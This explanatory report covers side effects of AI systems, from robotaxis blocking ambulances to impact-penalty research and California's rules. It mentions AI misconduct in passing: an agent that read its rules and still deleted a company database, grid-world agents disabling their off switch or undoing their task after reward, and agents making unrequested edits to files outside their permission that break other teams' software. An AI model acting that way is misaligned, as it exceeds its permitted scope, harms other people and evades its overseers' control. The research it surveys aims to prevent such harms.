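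The benefits and harms of robotaxis fall partly on different people. A patient who waits 40 minutes for an ambulance gains nothing from a crash prevented across town, and never agreed to the trade-off. In 2023, San Francisco officials found that the reported stops were concentrated on downtown streets and on streets with bus routes or bike lanes, so people who never ride in a robotaxi bear much of the harm. But pedestrians and cyclists also get some of the largest reductions in injuries, and without robotaxis, the patient might have been hit by a human driver the week before. The patient who waited is easy to identify and has a legitimate complaint, but nobody can identify the people who escaped a crash.

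Companies can reduce obstruction without giving up the safety benefit. Since July 2026, California has required them to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, so dispatchers shouldn't have to wait on hold as they did in the blackout. Hiring more people to answer these calls doesn't make a car more likely to hit a pedestrian. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so its staff can respond sooner.

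The net-benefit argument is therefore a good reason not to ban robotaxis from city streets, but it does little to justify letting them block ambulances. California's regulators can restrict the cars where they are hazardous without banning them everywhere. When the DMV decided in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were a hazard in freeway construction zones, it took them off the freeways but let them keep driving on city streets, where Waymo has shown a large reduction in injuries.

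## Can a system be designed to avoid side effects it was never told about?

Weld and Etzioni (1994) described this problem in *The First Law of Robotics*, more than thirty years before PocketOS lost its database. They imagined a software agent that is told to reduce disk usage below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup. They proposed two kinds of rule to prevent this in planning programs, which work out a sequence of actions before they start.

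A *dont-disturb* rule names a condition that no action may break, for example that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. If the condition holds for a file at the start, it must hold after every step. A *restore* rule lets the agent break a condition as long as it restores the condition by the end. For example, an agent that has to uncompress old mail to search it should compress it again afterwards. Dont-disturb rules take priority over the user's orders, which take priority over restore rules.

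Suppose the planner is considering deleting a paper to free up space:

1. It compares the effects of deletion with every dont-disturb rule and finds a conflict, because the paper isn't on tape.
2. It looks for a way to remove the conflict, such as copying the paper to tape first.
3. If it can't find one, it drops the deletion and looks for another way to free up space.
4. If no other plan works, it refuses the order.

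Unlike PocketOS's agent, which could read its written rules and then fail to follow them, this planner can't include a forbidden action in its plan. But Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information, that its actions have predictable effects and that only the agent changes the world. If the planner had wrongly believed that the deletion would affect only staging, it would have found no conflict and would also have deleted PocketOS's database.

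Like a penalty for breaking a vase, the rules also protect only what somebody thought to list.

### A general penalty for change

An *impact penalty* is a cost for changing the environment more than the task requires, whatever the change is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

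Here *r* is the ordinary task reward, *s* is the situation after the agent's action, and *s*′ is the *baseline* situation it is compared with. The *deviation measure* *d* gives the size of the difference, and *β* sets how much the difference counts.

The penalty's weight, *β*, matters because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so a ban on irreversible changes would prevent it from doing the task. With a suitable *β*, the penalty can be large enough that the robot won't walk through a vase to save a minute, but smaller than the reward for making breakfast.

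Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by *relative reachability*, which is based on how many situations the agent can still bring about. They define the reachability of situation *y* from situation *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[*γ*ᴺ]

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount *γ* is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes distant situations count as harder to reach. The deviation is then

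*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

where *S* is the set of all situations, |*S*| is how many there are, and the sum runs over every situation *x* in *S*. In words, *d* is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

In a very small example, a robot is either at the start or at the door, and a vase is either whole or broken, which makes four situations. Set *γ* to 1, so that *R* is 1 for a situation the robot can certainly reach and 0 for one it can't. If the robot had done nothing, it could still reach all four. Once it has broken the vase, it can't reach the two situations with a whole vase, so

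*d* = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

If the robot walks around the vase, *d* is 0. Suppose that reaching the door earns 10 points and each minute subtracts 1. The route through the vase takes 2 minutes and the detour takes 4. If the designer applies the penalty once, on arrival, the robot scores 8 − 0.5*β* through the vase and 6 around it. It takes the detour whenever *β* is greater than 4, even though nobody told it that vases matter.

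An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability increases the penalty with each broken vase, but the increases shrink quickly, because in a model like this one each further broken vase halves the number of situations the robot can still reach. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so a robot that has broken ten has almost no incentive to avoid breaking another.

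The older measure also failed in the *AI Safety Gridworlds* environment where a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box in any direction leaves the agent on the wrong side of it, so the agent can't return to the exact starting arrangement. The agent therefore received the full penalty on either route and took the shorter one, which jams the box into a corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

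A designer couldn't use the exact formula in a real house, because it requires computing how reachable every situation is from every other one. A model with only 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion situations, and so about 10¹⁸ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical for anything more complex than small grids, and suggest using a set of representative situations instead.

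### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid comparing every pair of situations by using a short list of other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals:

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Each *auxiliary reward*, numbered *i*, stands for one of the other goals. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how much of it the agent could expect to collect by taking action *a* in situation *s* and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's new reward is

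*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

where *R* is the task reward, *λ* is the weight of the penalty, and SCALE is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals: putting the vase on a shelf, standing by the window and sorting books. If the robot does nothing now, it could later collect 10 points for any of them. If it breaks the vase, it could collect 0 points for the vase goal and still 10 for either of the others. PENALTY is then 10 and SCALE is 30, so with *λ* at 0.67, the researchers' default, breaking the vase lowers the robot's reward by 0.67 × 10/30, or about 0.22 points.

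The designer in this example chose a goal that involves a vase, but random rewards can work too. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box world. They explain that many goals depend on the same things. For example, damage to a factory's equipment interferes with making every kind of widget, including the kind the designer will turn out to want.

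The method was tested in five small grid worlds where an agent could jam a box in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back in danger, or stop a pallet from reaching someone. An agent using the method with an accurate model of the world behaved well in all five. An ordinary learning agent did so in two, and relative reachability with its original settings did so in three. A version of the new method that learns without a model failed the off-switch test.

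The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized as much for gaining ability as for losing it. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off switch gains options compared with one that lets itself be turned off. When they penalized only losses, the agent disabled the switch. But penalizing gains also discourages useful change. A robot that clears a blocked corridor can reach more rooms than before, so it may receive a larger penalty for clearing the corridor than for leaving it blocked.

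### What should the system compare its effects with?

The most obvious baseline is the state of the environment when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only had to cross the room, but it also took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once the customer had eaten it.

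An *inaction baseline* instead uses the situation that would exist now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But the agent may undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. The agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

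Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares the outcome of each action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent is penalized once, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. Some effects take several steps to appear, so the agent also has to simulate what would happen later in both cases. Across Krakovna and colleagues' tests, this baseline was among the best choices when combined with either relative reachability or attainable utility.

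However, it also removes the incentive to clean up. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the future broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't cancel that penalty. Weld and Etzioni's restore rules would have made the robot close the door, but only if someone had written a rule about doors.

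| Baseline | What the agent compares with the present | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The situation when it began | It prevents changes that other people want |
| Inaction | The situation if it had never acted | It undoes its task after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The situation if it had skipped its latest action | It has no reason to clean up after itself |

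### Why "do nothing" fails on a bend

Doing nothing is harmless for a robot standing in a kitchen, but a car that does nothing on a winding road will go straight at a curve and crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if side effects are measured against doing nothing, the car would not be penalized for spilling coffee inside or splashing a pedestrian, because the crash would have spilled the coffee and hit the pedestrian.

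Attainable utility preservation could do even worse here. A car that steers around the bend can still pursue many goals, while a wrecked car can pursue hardly any. The formula would count that difference as a very large impact of steering and penalize the car for staying on the road.

The designer could choose a safer default than doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but they say such a default is hard to define for every task. A controlled stop is easier to define, and robotaxi companies already use one. But if stopping is the baseline, a car that stops in front of an ambulance hasn't deviated from it, so the penalty wouldn't cover the kind of harm that robotaxis caused in the San Francisco blackout. Lindner and colleagues say that choosing a safe baseline for continuous control is an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties in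 such systems.

### What a penalty for change can't distinguish

Even with a good baseline, a general penalty may measure how large a change is without measuring how bad it is. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases 2 tonnes of a toxic chemical and another makes the same product but releases 10 tonnes of oxygen. The system will choose the toxic reaction. If the designer increases the penalty, the system will still choose the toxic reaction until the penalty is so high that the system shuts down the plant.

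Attainable utility preservation can take values into account if the designer chooses auxiliary rewards that reflect them. But then somebody has to specify what matters, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary. The penalty would also discourage good side effects, such as capturing carbon dioxide, even if the plant could do so at no cost.

Lindner and colleagues also describe environments that are very sensitive to small changes. When a robot moves around, it disturbs the air and may eventually change the weather. The better an agent could predict such effects, the more of its actions would count as having a large impact, and with detailed predictions almost all of them would. With a high penalty on impact, the agent would do nothing, and with a low one it might also ignore serious damage.

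The penalty's weight, *λ*, is hard to set even in simpler worlds. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent never reached its goal when *λ* was above 1, and small values began to allow side effects in the box world. They suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range can be very narrow. If the agent is useless at 0.8 and dangerous at 0.6, a designer who lowers the weight in steps of 0.2 will skip the safe value between them.

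Impact penalties are best at preventing actions that remove options, such as breaking a vase or deleting a file. Splashing a pedestrian with puddle water adds almost nothing to a car's penalty under either measure, so somebody still has to tell the system that splashing people is bad.

### Trading a few minutes for fewer splashes

In 2020, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein published a method for systems that learn about their side effects after deployment. The system keeps its original objective and gets a separate penalty for side effects. The user sets the *slack*, the amount of task performance the system may give up to reduce this penalty.

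Suppose a car can choose between three routes:

| Route | Time | People splashed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 minutes | 20 |
| Middle | 12 minutes | 3 |
| Long | 16 minutes | 0 |

With a slack of 5 minutes, the car works out its route as follows:

1. It finds the shortest possible time, which is 10 minutes.
2. It adds the slack, which gives a limit of 15 minutes, and rules out the long route.
3. It compares the two remaining routes by how many people they splash and takes the 12-minute one.

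With a slack of 1 minute it would have to take the direct route, and with 6 it would take the long one.

A designer could instead add a penalty of *p* minutes for each splash, as with the wet and dry routes earlier. The routes then total 10 + 20*p*, 12 + 3*p* and 16 minutes, so the car takes the middle route only if *p* is between about 0.12 and 1.33. Setting a slack also requires judgment, but passengers can more easily say how late they are willing to be than how many minutes avoiding a splash is worth.

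Saisubramanian and colleagues also calculate the smallest slack that would avoid side effects entirely. They remove every action that causes one, solve the task again and compare the results. In this example, only the 16-minute route is left, so the smallest slack is 16 − 10 = 6 minutes. If no route is left, the side effect is unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack. The system uses all the slack it gets, however small the benefit. If the user allows 6 minutes, the car will spend 4 more minutes than on the middle route to spare the last 3 people.

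### Which kind of feedback works best?

The car also has to learn which actions cause splashes. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of feedback on two simulated tasks, driving past puddles and pushing a box across a floor with rugs. The system used the feedback to predict penalties for situations it hadn't asked about, then planned again.

| Feedback | How it works | Result |
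|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | A person states the penalty for randomly chosen actions | Side effects fell significantly after 500 answers |
| Strict approval | A person rejects any randomly chosen action with a side effect | Similar, but worse when some side effect was unavoidable |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only actions with severe side effects | The system didn't learn about mild ones |
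| Correction | A person watches the system and replaces bad actions | It needed few examples |
| Demonstration | A person does the task and the system looks for differences | Better than no feedback, but more demonstrations didn't always help |
| Exploration | The system tries actions in a simulator that reports penalties | It learned within a reasonable number of trial runs |

Strict approval did badly with unavoidable side effects because it doesn't distinguish mild ones from severe ones. If every route crosses a rug, a person who rejects all of them gives the robot no way to pick the least harmful. Demonstrations contain no information about places the person never went. Correction uses a person's answers efficiently but requires someone to watch the system constantly, which defeats much of the purpose of a robot meant to work unattended.

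The amount of feedback is also a problem, since some of the tests used up to 7,000 answers, far more than most owners would give. The results also got worse when the car's description of its surroundings left out puddles and pedestrians.

The researchers compared their method with a modified version of relative reachability, which did poorly when it had to rely on a learned model of side effects. With a perfect model, it sometimes did about as well as an agent that knew every penalty in advance. The comparison wasn't possible without the modification, so the results aren't strong evidence against the original method.

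The three routes show why the researchers exclude safety-critical effects. Suppose the two shorter routes would injure people instead of splashing them. With a slack of 5 minutes, the 16-minute route is still too slow, so the car would take the 12-minute route and injure three people. The researchers recommend redesigning the system to deal with such harms. Learning from feedback would also be unacceptable if the system had to injure people before anyone could tell it to stop.

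### Asking before changing anything

A more cautious system could ask permission first. Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed such a method in 2018, which Saisubramanian and colleagues describe in their survey. The robot's model lists features of its surroundings, such as the state of a rug or the position of a chair, and marks those that might be off limits. The robot first looks for a plan that changes none of the marked features. If it finds one, it goes ahead without asking. Otherwise, it asks a person which of them it may change and plans again.

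The robot chooses the questions that make its largest possible regret as small as it can, a rule called *minimax regret*. Regret is how much worse the robot's plan turns out than the best plan it could have made if it had known all the answers.

Suppose a robot is unsure about 12 features of a house, and can deliver a box either by crossing a rug or by moving a chair and opening a door. Asking about every feature would take 12 questions. If the robot asks about the rug first and the owner says yes, it needs only one. If the owner says no, it has to ask about the chair and perhaps the door, for a total of two or three questions. If the owner also says no to the chair, the robot has no permitted route and refuses to deliver the box.

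This refusal is right if the rug is an heirloom, but it also denies the delivery to an owner who would tolerate a little dirt. In a house with rugs everywhere, the robot might never deliver anything. A later version of the method, from 2020, stops work when it finds that side effects are unavoidable. The slack method would instead choose the route that dirties the rugs least. As another way to limit the number of questions, Lindner and colleagues suggest that the system compute an impact penalty and ask for feedback only when the penalty is high.

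Asking people about side effects works only if they read the questions, which Gaubert didn't do before approving the clean-up that deleted his worktrees. If a system asked 12 questions about every task, its owner would probably get used to saying yes to all of them.

### From small grids to newer systems

In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, the Game of Life worlds where damage is measured by comparison with a copy the agent never touched. They used a single randomly generated auxiliary reward. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest drop in performance. This was an important advance over tests on grids with a handful of squares, but SafeLife is still a simulation with simple rules, and good results in it don't show that the method would protect a customer database.

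More recent research addresses how to set the penalty's weight, *λ*. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lets the designer replace the auxiliary goals with any scoring function and adjusts *λ* while the system is running. The method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A simple rule illustrates how adjusting *λ* can limit this rate. Suppose the target is one bad outcome in 100 tasks, and the system raises *λ* by 0.99 after each bad outcome and lowers it by 0.01 after each good one. These changes cancel out only if 1% of outcomes are bad, so *λ* rises on average as long as the rate is higher.

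This is a good answer to Lindner and colleagues' objection about choosing the weight in advance. But a long-run rate may mean little to people harmed by the early mistakes, and the system can adjust to a bad outcome only after somebody notices it.

Researchers are also making it easier for people to correct robots. Earlier methods treated a push on a robot as evidence of what the person wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of moving objects in the robot's surroundings. For example, an owner who rolls up a rug before the robot arrives might teach it that rugs matter. The method is for learning rewards in general, so it isn't direct evidence about side effects caused by real robots.

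### When one agent does another a favor

Most of these methods assume a single agent. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies side effects that arise when software agents help each other. In its simulated company, two agents called Alice and Bob work on separate coding tasks in the same collection of files. Alice's task requires a change to a file that only Bob has permission to edit. She is supposed to request the change from a reviewer, but the reviewer stops responding. Nobody has asked Bob to help, and he earns nothing for helping, but he can read Alice's messages.

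If Bob makes the change himself, the researchers call it a *favor*. On "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks the software of another team that isn't there to object. In one example, Alice's program needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time. Bob raises the limit in a shared setting from 100 to 1,000, which changes it for every program in the company. Every trap has a safe alternative, and here Bob could have added a separate setting for Alice's program. The damage is a side effect in the narrow sense, because both agents can pass their own tests while the other team's software fails.

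A favor counts as harmful if undoing it makes the other team's tests pass again. Across four models, 43.7% of favors on trap tasks were harmful. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and as high as 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

They then tried to reduce the harm with GPT-6 Luna, with 20 runs of 10 trap tasks per condition. In the penalty condition, both agents lost 10 points each time an absent team's test failed. The share of favors that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of tasks in which Bob completed a favor also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and Alice's success rate fell by the same amount.

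In two other conditions, the agents lost no points, but before the next task they got a report on what had broken. *Raw feedback* listed the failed tests and the files responsible. *Causal feedback* also identified the exact change that caused each failure. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the 200 tasks in each condition.

| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Favors that caused harm | Harmful favors | Safe favors |
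|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favors and increased the number of safe ones, although Bob helped less often overall. Sometimes he found a safer way to help, and sometimes he did nothing. In one case, he stopped making a change that was already safe. Causal feedback left about as many harmful favors as the penalty but produced 31 more safe ones, so it seems the better choice if help is valuable.

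The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing points, because agents in the penalty condition also received repeated reports of how many tests had failed. Since feedback without a penalty worked about as well, much of the improvement may have come from the information. The results also come from a single model, and the difference in harm rates between the penalty and causal feedback could easily be due to chance.

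Both remedies depended on tests that the absent teams had already written, so they could protect only what those tests covered. The agents also learned by breaking things. This did no lasting harm in the experiment because the researchers reset the files after every task, but an agent learning this way at a company could damage customers' bookings, which the company can't reset.

Choudhury and colleagues also told agents to make only the changes their own tasks required. This eliminated favors and the harm they caused, but Alice could no longer get the changes she needed. In a smaller test, the researchers kept the reviewer available throughout. Bob did no favors, and Alice's success rate rose from 54% to 93%.

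## What can operators, regulators and users do after a side effect is found?

A company that learns its delivery robots block curb ramps can take the robots off the pavements, keep them away from certain places, change their software, change the surroundings, or leave things as they are. The best choice depends on how severe the effect is, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the company can tell where it will happen next.

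| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the service | The harm is severe or irreversible, and nobody knows what triggers it | People who rely on the service lose it |
| Restrict where or when it runs | The harm happens mostly in places or conditions the operator can identify | Harm elsewhere continues |
| Update the software | The effect is avoidable, and the system can observe what leads to it | The update may fail or cause a new side effect |
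| Change the surroundings | A small change prevents the effect, and few places need it | Somebody has to do the work |
| Accept the effect | It is mild or unavoidable, and the people it affects agree | The operator may never ask those people |

Restricting a system can prevent most of a side effect with much less loss of service than suspending it. Suppose a robotaxi fleet makes 20,000 trips a day, and 80% of its street blockages happen on narrow streets that only 10% of its trips use. Avoiding those streets would prevent 80% of the blockages and lose 2,000 trips a day. Suspending the service would prevent the other 20%, but the city would also lose the remaining 18,000 trips.

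Operators can also use one response while they prepare another. After its smoke incident, Zoox took a temporary measure and then introduced new software.

### Why an update needs new tests

Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows that a first repair may not be enough. In May 2026, the company paused its freeway rides in connection with a recall over how its cars detected these zones, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. The rides resumed later that year, but on November 5, three Waymos drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame.

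An update can also work as its developers intended and still cause a new problem. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said that fire engines have ended up nose to nose with a Waymo that noticed the siren and stopped. Stopping for a siren is often right, but here it blocked the engine. A developer who tested an update only for whether cars notice sirens and stop would have counted this as a success.

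A careful retest would therefore have several stages:

1. Repeat the situation that caused the side effect, with variations in weather, traffic and road layout.
2. Rerun the older tests, in case the update broke something that used to work.
3. Run the old and new software on the same recorded trips and examine every difference in behavior, including differences nobody expected.
4. Release the update to a small part of the fleet before the rest.

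The last stage is necessary because rare effects take many trips to find. If the original side effect occurred once in 10,000 trips, the company would need about 30,000 trips without it to be 95% confident that the update had lowered the rate. Ten test cars making 20 trips a day each would take 150 days. A fleet of 1,000 cars would take a day and a half, but any new side effect would appear across the city at once. Releasing the update to 50 cars would take a month and limit the damage.

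California leaves most of these decisions to the companies. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to get new approval before it runs its cars on a new type of road or in a new area, raises their top speed by more than 15 mph, or removes a restriction, such as one on driving in fog. The article doesn't list ordinary software updates, although they can change how every car in a fleet behaves.

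When a company does need new approval, it must usually drive at least 25,000 test miles. If an average trip is 5 miles, that is 5,000 trips. A side effect that occurs once in 10,000 trips would then have about a 61% chance of not appearing. The mileage requirement can reveal common problems, but the company has to find most of the rare ones in other ways.

### Graduated restrictions in California

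Before 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, so it had to negotiate a voluntary cut in Cruise's fleet in August 2023, as the California State Assembly explains. A regulator with only drastic penalties may do nothing about moderate side effects, because taking all of a company's cars off the road seems excessive.

Under rules it adopted on April 28, 2026, the DMV can reduce the number of cars, their operating hours or their operating area, bar them from certain types of road or weather, or require a person in each car. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can impose a restriction immediately. The company may ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To get it lifted, the company has to submit data showing how it has fixed the problem.

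The DMV restricted Waymo in this way on November 11, 2026, when it banned the company's driverless cars from California's freeways. It cited the Burlingame incident and another the next day, when a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that the construction-zone incident involved no injuries or collisions. But a regulator that waited for a collision would have acted only after a car had hit a road worker.

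Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's order didn't apply in those cities, but pausing there too was reasonable, because a weakness in how the software handles construction zones probably isn't limited to one state.

### What the emergency rules require

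Three other parts of California's rules took effect on July 1, 2026. They are easy to misread, partly because summaries leave out when each deadline starts and what must happen before it.

Someone who knows the car's situation must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, whether they call by phone or through a device on the car. The company's staff must be able to keep the car still, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The rule applies to cars and vans under 10,001 pounds. It sets no deadline for moving the car, so a company could meet the 30-second requirement and still take half an hour to clear the street.

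**Emergency geofences.** An emergency official can send a company a message that sets a geofence, or virtual boundary, around a place such as a burning building. The company then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that cars already inside must leave, but the two-minute limit applies only to giving the instruction. A car stuck in traffic might get the instruction after 90 seconds and leave 20 minutes later.

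A geofence also has no effect until an official sends it. An official might not have had time to mark the area on a map before the Zoox car drove into the smoke in Las Vegas.

A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The company must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The Assembly's paper gives January 1, 2026 as the starting date, but the official text gives July 1.

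The notice carries no fixed penalty, whereas a human driver would have to pay a fine and could eventually lose their license. The process for reporting notices to the DMV also has a weakness. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company representative, and only the company is required to send it to the DMV. An officer who doesn't stop the car must send the DMV a copy directly. If officers did this for every notice, the DMV could check whether companies forward them all.

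### Fines that start in 2028

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed SB 1246, which allows fines for robotaxi companies whose vehicles block emergency crews. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes the threshold as more than 30 minutes of blocking. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), the count starts later, when an official asks the company to send a technician.

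Suppose a robotaxi stops in front of a fire station at 6:00. The firefighters spend 15 minutes on the phone trying to get it moved, ask for a technician at 6:15, and have a clear street at 6:40. The car has blocked them for 40 minutes, but only the 25 minutes after they asked for a technician count towards the threshold, so this fine doesn't apply. Firefighters would benefit from asking for a technician in their first call, though under the law they are expected to ask only once they decide that remote staff can't deal with the problem.

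The fine is at most $10,000 per car. A company can also be fined up to $5,000 each time it fails to dispatch a technician immediately when a car is stuck or an official asks for one. A city or county has to sue for either fine, and the court considers how serious the harm was, whether it had happened before and whether the company could have prevented it.

During the San Francisco blackout, at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews and 63 retrievals were done by hand. If all three cars had passed the 30-minute threshold and a court had counted a dispatch violation for every retrieval, the maximum penalty would have been 3 × $10,000 + 63 × $5,000 = $345,000. That may be enough to pay for some technicians, but losing freeway access is probably a much stronger incentive for a company of Waymo's size.

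The law's staffing requirements may be its more useful part. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), written for a group that represents cities and supported the bill, points out that companies previously had no duty to send anyone to a stuck car. Under the new law, companies must also have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for help, which Waymo lacked in the blackout. Their communications capacity must be enough for the largest number of simultaneous requests they have planned for.

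However, each company works out that largest number itself, and the staffing duty doesn't apply when the wider phone network fails, as it might in an earthquake. None of the law takes effect until July 1, 2028, so a city can't use it to fine anyone for a blocked ambulance before then.

### Texas, and whether the rules work

Texas, where Waymo also operates, tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders there. The new rules require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Licensing lets the state withhold permission to operate from a company whose vehicles keep blocking ambulances. Emergency response plans help only if they work on the street, and California had required similar plans since 2018, well before the blackout.

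There is little evidence yet about whether any of these rules reduce harm. San Francisco's Fourth of July jam happened three days after California's emergency rules took effect, which is too soon to judge them. Waymo's stopped cars needed remote help at the same rate in the quarters before and after July 1. The rules may still have helped, because they are meant to get a car out of an ambulance's way faster, which a count of stops doesn't measure.

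The first full quarter of immobilization reports covers July to September 2026, so there are no earlier reports of this kind to compare them with. Regulators would learn more by comparing how long cars blocked emergency crews before and after the rules, but nobody systematically recorded those delays beforehand. The freeway ban is the clearest result so far. It keeps Waymo's driverless cars out of freeway construction zones, but it can't show whether Waymo will fix the cause.

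### Changing the surroundings instead of the system

A homeowner whose robot dirties the rug can roll up the rug. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), Saisubramanian and Zilberstein turn this idea into a method. A person makes small changes to the surroundings so that the system does less damage, while the system continues to pursue its original objective. For a box-carrying robot, the method works roughly as follows:

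1. The robot plans its fastest route, which crosses the rug.
2. The person estimates the damage. If it is tolerable, nothing needs to change.
3. Otherwise, the person considers a list of possible changes, such as covering the rug or moving a shelf, and rules out any that would slow the robot too much.
4. From the rest, the person picks the change that best balances less damage against the effort of making it.
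5. The robot plans again in the changed room.

Suppose the rug gets 10 stains a month. A plastic cover takes 5 minutes to lay and prevents 9 of them. Moving a shelf takes an hour and prevents all 10, but doubles the robot's delivery time. If the owner accepts a delay of at most 10%, the cover is the better choice even though one stain a month remains.

The robot doesn't have to learn that stains are bad, or even detect the rug. This is an advantage over learning from feedback, which works poorly when the system's description of its surroundings leaves out relevant details. In simulated box-pushing and driving tasks, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein reduced side effects without preventing the system from completing its task. Many of the people they surveyed said they were willing to make such changes.

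The simulations don't show who should do the work. If 100,000 customers each spend 10 minutes a week moving rugs for a robot, that adds up to about 870,000 hours a year. A company that could fix the problem with 20,000 hours of engineering should do so, but it has little reason to if its customers are already moving the rugs for free. Environment shaping makes the most sense when a single change is enough, when the person who benefits from the robot makes the change, or when the change is a stopgap until the company releases an update.

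On public streets, the people who change the surroundings for an AI system often don't benefit from it, such as a firefighter who puts out cones for a robotaxi or a dispatcher who draws a geofence. In July 2026, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan proposed that companies pay a fee when their cars impede an emergency response or cause a false emergency report. The fee would shift some of the burden to the company, and unlike the state's fines, it could cover short delays.

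### What users say they will tolerate

Accepting a side effect is reasonable only if the people it affects accept it. *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein, 2021) reports surveys about this, one on a robot vacuum and another on a self-driving car, each with 183 respondents.

Respondents were willing to tolerate side effects that didn't threaten safety, but wanted the system to minimize them. They were also willing to help by giving feedback or rearranging their surroundings. They expected to lose trust in a system that didn't reduce its side effects over time. This suggests that a company can keep its customers after a mild side effect if it visibly works on the problem, but will lose more of their trust the longer it does nothing.

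With 183 respondents, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between the car and the vacuum wouldn't mean much. A bigger problem is that respondents were predicting their own behavior. Someone who agrees in a survey to move the furniture may stop after the third week, and someone who calls a splash unacceptable may still take the cheapest taxi. The survey also asked about the attitudes of users, who get something in return for the side effects, so it is weak evidence of what a pedestrian or a patient in an ambulance would accept.

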